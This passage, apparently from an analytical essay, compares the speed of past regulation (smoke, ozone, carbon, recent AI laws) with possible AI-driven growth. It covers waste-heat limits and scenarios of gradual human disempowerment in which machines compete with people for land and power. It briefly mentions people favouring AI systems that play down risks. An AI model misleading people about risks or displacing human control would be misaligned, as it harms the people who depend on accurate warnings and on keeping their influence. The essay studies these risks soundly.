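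Each delay in the table runs from early, credible evidence to an enforceable rule that covered most of the sources. Other starting dates are defensible, especially for smoke.

| Harm | Early evidence | Effective rule | Delay | Growth of an economy at 3 percent a year | Delay that allows the same growth at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London smoke | 1880 | 1956 | 76 years | 9.8 times | 7.6 years |
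| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years | 1.6 times | 1.5 years |
| Carbon dioxide | 1979 | None worldwide | 47 years so far | 4.1 times | 4.7 years |

Ozone was the easiest case because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop and sell substitutes. Smoke came from millions of fireplaces, and carbon dioxide comes from almost every industry. The source of the harm therefore seems to matter more than the state of the science, which was strong in all three cases well before governments acted.

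### When output ran ahead of living standards

Growth has also outpaced protection across whole societies. In the United States, output per person rose by more than 1 percent a year in the decades before the Civil War, but men born around 1860 were on average about an inch shorter than those born around 1830. Height reflects how well children eat and how often they are ill, so economic historians read the decline as a sign of worsening health. Canals and railroads spread disease, growing towns lacked clean water, and food became more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

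Most of the measurements come from army records, and some economists suspect the decline in height only reflects a change in who enlisted. If taller and healthier men had better civilian jobs as the economy grew, fewer of them would have enlisted. Ariell Zimran corrected for this in 2019 and still found a decline of more than half an inch. Average height did not return to its 1830 level until the cohorts born around the 1920s, after cities had begun to filter and chlorinate their water.

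The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named the period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of factory towns in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew faster than output. Other historians use different price data and find a shorter or milder pause.

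These two cases suggest different answers about AI. In Allen's account, the pause ended mainly because factory owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the demand for workers. Such a lag could shrink as growth speeds up. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would expand by 46 percent in about 15 months. But a city that needs clean water has to identify the disease, persuade taxpayers and dig up its streets, and growth doesn't automatically speed up the first two. Even a short delay can permanently harm a child, because an adult who was badly fed at three can't grow taller later.

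### Two AI laws

Some of the first AI laws came quickly and others slowly. Fake pornographic videos of real people, made with AI, began spreading online in late 2017. The US Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, about eight and a half years after the videos appeared, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. An economy growing at 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, would become nearly 13 times as large in that time.

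California moved faster on companion chatbots. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one. In January 2026, 23 months later, a California law took effect that requires such services to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would become about 1.65 times as large in 23 months, which would take about 17 years at 3 percent. By that standard, a legislature can already work fast enough for an AI economy.

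But the harm was unusually easy to see, with a named victim and a grieving family. A similar death in Belgium had already made news in early 2023, and counting from then, the delay was nearly three years. It is also too early to know how well the law works. Meanwhile, AI kept advancing. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that models can complete grows about fiftyfold in 23 months.

### Could AI speed up the institutions too?

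AI can help with much of rulemaking. It could search hospital records and satellite images for early signs of harm, draft a law in an afternoon, and test thousands of possible compromises before negotiators meet. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. He also argues that gradual harms are less urgent than a sudden seizure of power, because people will understand them better as they unfold and will have better AI to respond with. People also have a strong reason to stop a harm that threatens all of them.

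This is a reasonable way to compare gradual harms with sudden ones, but "gradual" has to mean slow relative to the response. A harm that takes ten years to become obvious leaves little room for error if the economy grows about 14-fold in that time, as it would at 30 percent a year. Davidson also describes how the help could fail. People might come to prefer AI systems that play down the risks, and treat warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their way of life.

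The history of protecting the ozone layer shows which steps AI could shorten. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and phasing out CFCs worldwide took another 23. If AI had made the first stage ten times as fast, the total would have dropped from 36 years to about 24. To keep up with growth of 30 percent a year, the whole process would have to take less than four years.

Fast growth does make replacement easier in one respect. The Clean Air Act required new furnaces to be smokeless as far as practicable. If nobody scraps old furnaces and the total number grows by 3 percent a year, such a rule covers 14 percent of them after five years. At 30 percent growth it covers 78 percent, because most of the furnaces are new. The old furnaces still smoke, but a rule adopted early in an industry's growth can shape most of what the industry later builds.

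A different reply is that the economy won't move so fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organizations do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) likewise argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in fields where mistakes can kill, adoption of AI lags decades behind invention.

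The evidence so far fits this view. METR estimated that one company's models were improving twice as fast as before, but economists still consider AI's effect on national productivity small. If organizations hold growth to 5 percent a year, the economy grows to 2.7 times its size during a 20-year delay, which is worse than 1.8 times but far less than 400 times.

Slow organizations are less reassuring if they delay remedies as much as harms. A software company can adopt AI without asking anyone, but a law to restrain it needs committees, votes and often courts. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence would bring a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, lawmaking will keep some of its human delays. Kapoor and colleagues don't want people to rely on delay, and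 call for serious reform of institutions and for defenses that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also ask whether drug testing could be faster, though a reform that removes a delay can also remove a check on harm.

### Why might institutions still fall behind?

A late rule is worth much less when losses are permanent. Suppose loggers clear 1 percent of a forest in the first year, and the pace of clearing grows with the economy. If protection arrives after 20 years, 73 percent of the forest is still standing at 3 percent growth. At 30 percent growth, the whole forest is gone by the end of the twelfth year. The model behind Proposition 4 does not include permanent losses.

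Delay also strengthens the opponents of a rule. An industry that has grown 400-fold before legislators propose to restrict it has far more profit to defend and more money for lobbyists. Officials may also come to depend on it for expertise, tax revenue or their next job, which economists call regulatory capture. Even if a law passes, its concessions do more damage when growth is faster. During a seven-year grace period like the one in the Clean Air Act, an economy expands by 23 percent if it grows at 3 percent a year and about eightfold if it grows at 30 percent.

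Rivalry between countries is the hardest problem. Duvenaud told Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep humans in charge of important decisions but will have no workable way to do so, because a country that slows down will fall behind. Voters could replace one party with another and get much the same policy. He noted that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

The Montreal Protocol shows that rival countries can sometimes agree on limits. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. According to UNEP, it was one of the first two environmental treaties that every country ratified. But no government thought CFCs would decide a war. A treaty on AI would have to offer much more to a country that believed it was ahead in AI.

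### Rules that don't have to wait

The Montreal Protocol also contains something close to the repeated corrections in Proposition 4. Members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the schedule for a substance the treaty already covers, and it takes effect without new ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. An adjustment that members agreed on in Quito in November 2018 took effect the following June, while an amendment they adopted in Kigali in October 2016 did not take effect until January 2019. An economy growing 30 percent a year would expand by about a fifth during the first delay and nearly double during the second.

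The Kigali amendment was necessary because the earlier correction had not accounted for warming. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. Members discussed the problem for six years before they agreed to work towards an amendment. They expect the cuts in HFCs to avoid about 0.4 degrees of warming.

A cap on total damage, like the limit on the fishery's catch, can remove the delay because nobody has to pass another law when output doubles, though inspectors still have to keep up with the industry. Setting the cap early also means facing the industry before it becomes powerful. But people can cap only the damage they know is possible. CFCs went on sale around 1930, and for more than forty years nobody knew they could harm the ozone layer.

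## Do physical limits bring the fixed budget back?

Unlike the harm from CFCs, the damage from a growing economy's waste heat is easy to predict centuries ahead. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car warms the air, the road and its brakes, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

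If energy use has to stop growing, the budget R may stop growing too, and the results on omitted attributes would then apply in their original form. How soon that happens depends on how fast energy use grows and on whether an economy can grow without using more energy.

### When would energy use match sunlight?

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), supplies the inputs for a simple estimate. People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square meter, and the Earth reflects 29.3 percent of it. The planet therefore absorbs about 123,000 terawatts, roughly 6,800 times as much as people use. If energy use grows continuously at a rate r, it will match the absorbed sunlight after

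ln(6,800)/r

years. That is about 380 years at 2.3 percent a year, a rate close to the historical average, and 59 years at 15 percent.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, errors in the inputs hardly change the date. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* (2023) puts human heat output at 23 terawatts. Starting from that figure brings the date forward by 11 years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one.

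### Why does heat become a problem sooner?

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much waste heat would warm an Earth-like planet. In their model,

warming = 288 × [(1 + H/S)^(1/4) − 1],

where 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, H is waste heat and S is absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If waste heat matched the absorbed sunlight, the planet would warm by about 54 degrees Celsius.

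Two thresholds come earlier. Ecological simulations suggest that rapid warming of about 6 degrees could cause global biodiversity to collapse. At about 42 degrees, so much water vapor would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space. The dates in the table come from applying this formula to Murphy's inputs.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3 percent growth | Years at 15 percent growth |
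|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | 6 °C | 280 | 42 |
| 72 percent | 42 °C | 370 | 57 |
| 100 percent | 54 °C | 380 | 59 |

The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula ignores changes in the atmosphere that would trap more heat. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) uses more detailed climate models, in which warming starts to reinforce itself once the planet absorbs 10 to 21 percent more energy. At 2.3 percent growth, reaching that threshold would take about 300 years. Waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have emitted.

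Switching to a clean fuel doesn't remove the limit. Fusion reactors would emit no carbon dioxide, but they would release heat that had been locked up in atomic nuclei. Solar panels add at most 30 percent as much heat as a reactor of the same power, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than arrives, and in this model, perfect panels covering the whole planet would warm it by about 27 degrees. Panels in space could beam down more energy, but all of it would add to the heat.

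Other remedies would also add little time. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy to a tenth would delay every date in the table by 100 years at 2.3 percent growth and by 15 years at 15 percent. Blocking all sunlight would end farming and delay the first threshold by about 110 years at the lower growth rate and 17 years at the higher one.

These thresholds are limits for living things. With enough cooling, a data center can run in weather that would kill people, so an optimizer that counted only what machines produce would have no reason to stop at 6 degrees of warming. A livable climate would be another attribute that its objective leaves out. As Abbot and Malani point out, the price of energy doesn't automatically include the harm from its heat, so governments would have to tax it.

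### How much closer does AI bring the limit?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that AI could make growth reach physical limits in decades instead of centuries. They calculate that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water after 1,000 years if energy use grew by 1 percent a year, and after 67 years at 15 percent. Fuel would last somewhat longer. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could power fusion reactors, to last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 147 years at 15 percent growth.

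The 67-year figure applies AI's growth rate to all the energy people use. In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith assume more plausibly that energy demand grows by 15 percent a year for AI and by 2 percent for everything else. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the world's energy supply. If only data centers' energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the boiling point would be about 106 years away instead of 67.

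Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) support the 15 percent rate for the next few years. Data centers used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused ones used 50 percent more. The agency expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year. But total electricity demand grew only 3 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

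Extending the 15 percent rate for a century is much harder to justify. After 39 years, data centers would use as much energy as the whole world does now, and their energy supply would then have to double every 4.6 years. The energy each AI task needs has been falling at least tenfold a year, although video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query.

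The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent in 2035, because most of the extra growth would be in services that need little energy. An economy of robots building factories and more robots would need far more energy. The dates for 15 percent growth are therefore best read as a warning about that kind of economy, which doesn't exist yet.

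### Can value grow without energy?

Most economists would reply that a limit on energy is not a limit on growth. Abbot and Malani stress that GDP is not a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia can be very valuable and take hardly any more energy to make than an old pill. Television lets millions of people watch a basketball game played on one court.

Growth in energy use depends on population, income per person, and how much output each unit of energy produces. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per person by 1.73 percent, and output per unit of energy by 1.2 percent. Energy use therefore grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2, or about 2.07 percent a year. If population stopped growing and energy efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could rise by 1.2 percent a year without any increase in energy use. After a century, people would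 be about 3.3 times as rich.

Abbot and Malani also model an economy that keeps growing at its historical rate and uses more energy whenever new ideas are not enough to sustain that rate. The outcome depends on β, which measures how much harder improvements become to find as technology advances. If β is 0.9, the economy never reaches the heat limit. If β is 1.1, it reaches the limit in less than 200 years. If β is 2.5, the median estimate across industries, it reaches the limit in less than 100 years.

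The results vary so much because energy accounts for only about 2 percent of output in the model. If technological progress falls short by 0.1 percentage points a year, energy use has to grow about 5 points faster to make up for it. A real economy would grow more slowly instead. The model is therefore weak evidence about dates, but it shows that growth without more energy depends on a steady supply of new ideas.

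Murphy thinks this kind of growth would soon stop. Suppose food, energy and materials make up half of the economy and can't expand any further. If the whole economy still grows tenfold each century, their share falls to 5 percent after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. These necessities would become almost free, which Murphy finds absurd because one person could then buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that if physical goods can't fall below a quarter of the economy, the economy can only double before it stops growing.

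This conclusion rests on a confusion between quantities and shares of spending. The price of food could rise with income, as the price of nursing care does in Baumol's account. People would then spend a quarter of their income on the same meals forever, while the films, medicines and software they bought with the rest could keep improving.

Murphy's argument still holds for the physical part of the economy, and many omitted attributes depend on that part. Forests need land even if economic growth comes from better films. If total land and energy are fixed, any that machines use is unavailable for forests or homes, even while GDP rises. Anyone whose income falls behind the average would also be able to afford less food each year.

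### Atoms and the speed of light

Over long enough periods, even growth in ideas looks doubtful. Holden Karnofsky points out in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that 2 percent annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Hanson has made a similar argument about an economy that doubles every 15 years, which would grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years.

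Karnofsky wrote a sequel, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, for readers who thought creativity could keep improving life without more materials. Nobody can rule that out, because no law of physics sets the value of an experience. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact number of atoms. If each atom could support a million of today's economies, 2 percent growth would last only about 700 years longer. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach Karnofsky's figure in about 540 years.

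Expanding into space would postpone the limits. Factories in orbit wouldn't heat the Earth, and the Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches our planet. Capturing all of it would allow another 930 years of growth in energy use at 2.3 percent a year, or 140 years at 15 percent.

After that, people or machines would need other stars, and they can't travel faster than light. If they spread in every direction at that speed, the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. Its growth rate after t years is therefore 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this the Asimov limit, calculate that energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach it in about 240 years. Real expansion would be far slower. Balbi and Lingam note that a chemical rocket would take about 100,000 years to reach the nearest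 stars.

A budget that grows with the cube of time never stops growing, but it grows too slowly to give much protection to the attributes that the objective leaves out. For example, when the budget grows by 0.3 percent a year, an attribute whose share of it shrinks by 1 percent a year loses resources.

Growth can therefore postpone the tradeoffs of a fixed budget but not end them. Their return doesn't immediately make anyone poorer. In Neth's example, a society at the corner with a budget of 1,000 keeps its utility of 9.96 when growth stops. But if the floor of beauty then keeps falling, happiness can no longer rise to make up for it, and each point of beauty lost lowers utility by almost a full point. After losing four points of beauty, the society is slightly worse off than at the start, when its utility was 6.

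### A comfortable period, then competition

Duvenaud expects two stages if AI systems take over the economy. In his interview with Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, he said that life would probably look very good for the average person at first. Goods and services would become cheap, and people would enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. They would have little power, but nobody would have much reason to take more from them.

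The second stage begins when the economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or power, becomes scarce again. People then have to compete with machines for it, much as copied agents compete until they earn only their running costs. Duvenaud doesn't claim to know which resource would run short first, and he calls this part of the story fuzzy.

Land could run short long before waste heat became dangerous. Suppose the economy runs on solar panels that turn 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, about what current cells achieve. At an average of 180 watts of sunlight per square meter, panels on a tenth of the world's land, nearly the area now used for crops, would produce about 30 times as much energy as people use now. Energy use would reach that level in about 150 years at 2.3 percent growth and in 23 years at 15 percent. Fusion could use less land, but the economy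 would reach the heat limit sooner.

### What is a long first stage worth?

A comfortable period of 150 years would be worth a great deal even if it ended badly, because five or six generations could live better than almost anyone in history. Many people alive today would never see the second stage. A period of 23 years would end within the lifetime of most people who saw it begin.

Faster growth makes the first stage richer at any given date, but also shorter. An economy that grows twice as fast towards the same limit reaches it in half the time and produces half as much in total on the way. Reaching the limit sooner is a gain if people keep their wealth afterwards. But if they lose it in the second stage, they have that wealth only in the years before the limit, and doubling the growth rate halves the number of those years.

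A long first stage also gives people time to secure what they want to keep. Reserving land for people and wildlife barely limits machines while they have plenty of room. It limits them more as land becomes scarce, so an agreement would be easier to reach in the first stage than in the second.

### Would protections last?

Wiblin expected people to make such a deal. Machines could use all the resources of space, so they would lose almost nothing by leaving people part of the Earth. An economy that captured all the Sun's light would lose only about one part in two billion of that light by giving up every ray that reaches the Earth.

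Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. He compared people to monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that valued the monkeys could protect the forest. Without one, the city grows piece by piece until somebody lives next to the forest and wants room for their children. The forest may be a tiny part of the world's land, but it is the land this neighbor can use.

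A protection can also fail without anyone breaking it. Duvenaud's example is property tax, which already pushes some older people out of their houses because the houses have risen in value and they can't afford the tax. If machines bid up the price of land, a 1 percent tax on its value could eventually exceed the owner's whole income. A right to land would therefore last longer if the tax on the land couldn't rise faster than the owner's income.

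People could also use up a reserve themselves. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year, the reserved land per person would halve every 70 years. Abbot and Malani calculate that at this rate, human body heat alone would bring the Earth to the waste heat limit in 1,400 years. Duvenaud thinks a guaranteed income for everyone would also eventually fail without some limit on reproduction. Population growth may stop without such a limit, because families have become smaller in most of the world.

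Wiblin suggested that AI could make agreements more durable. Rival groups might jointly build an AI system to enforce a division of resources, and each could inspect it to confirm that it would keep enforcing the division even after one side became much stronger. No treaty has ever had such an enforcer. But the system would enforce a bad agreement just as reliably, and Duvenaud worries about getting locked into one.

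He thinks the outcome depends on timing. People have a lot of influence now but are poor at coordinating globally. Later, better technology may make global agreements much easier, but people may have too little influence left to shape them. The faster the economy grows, the fewer years they have to reach an agreement before then.
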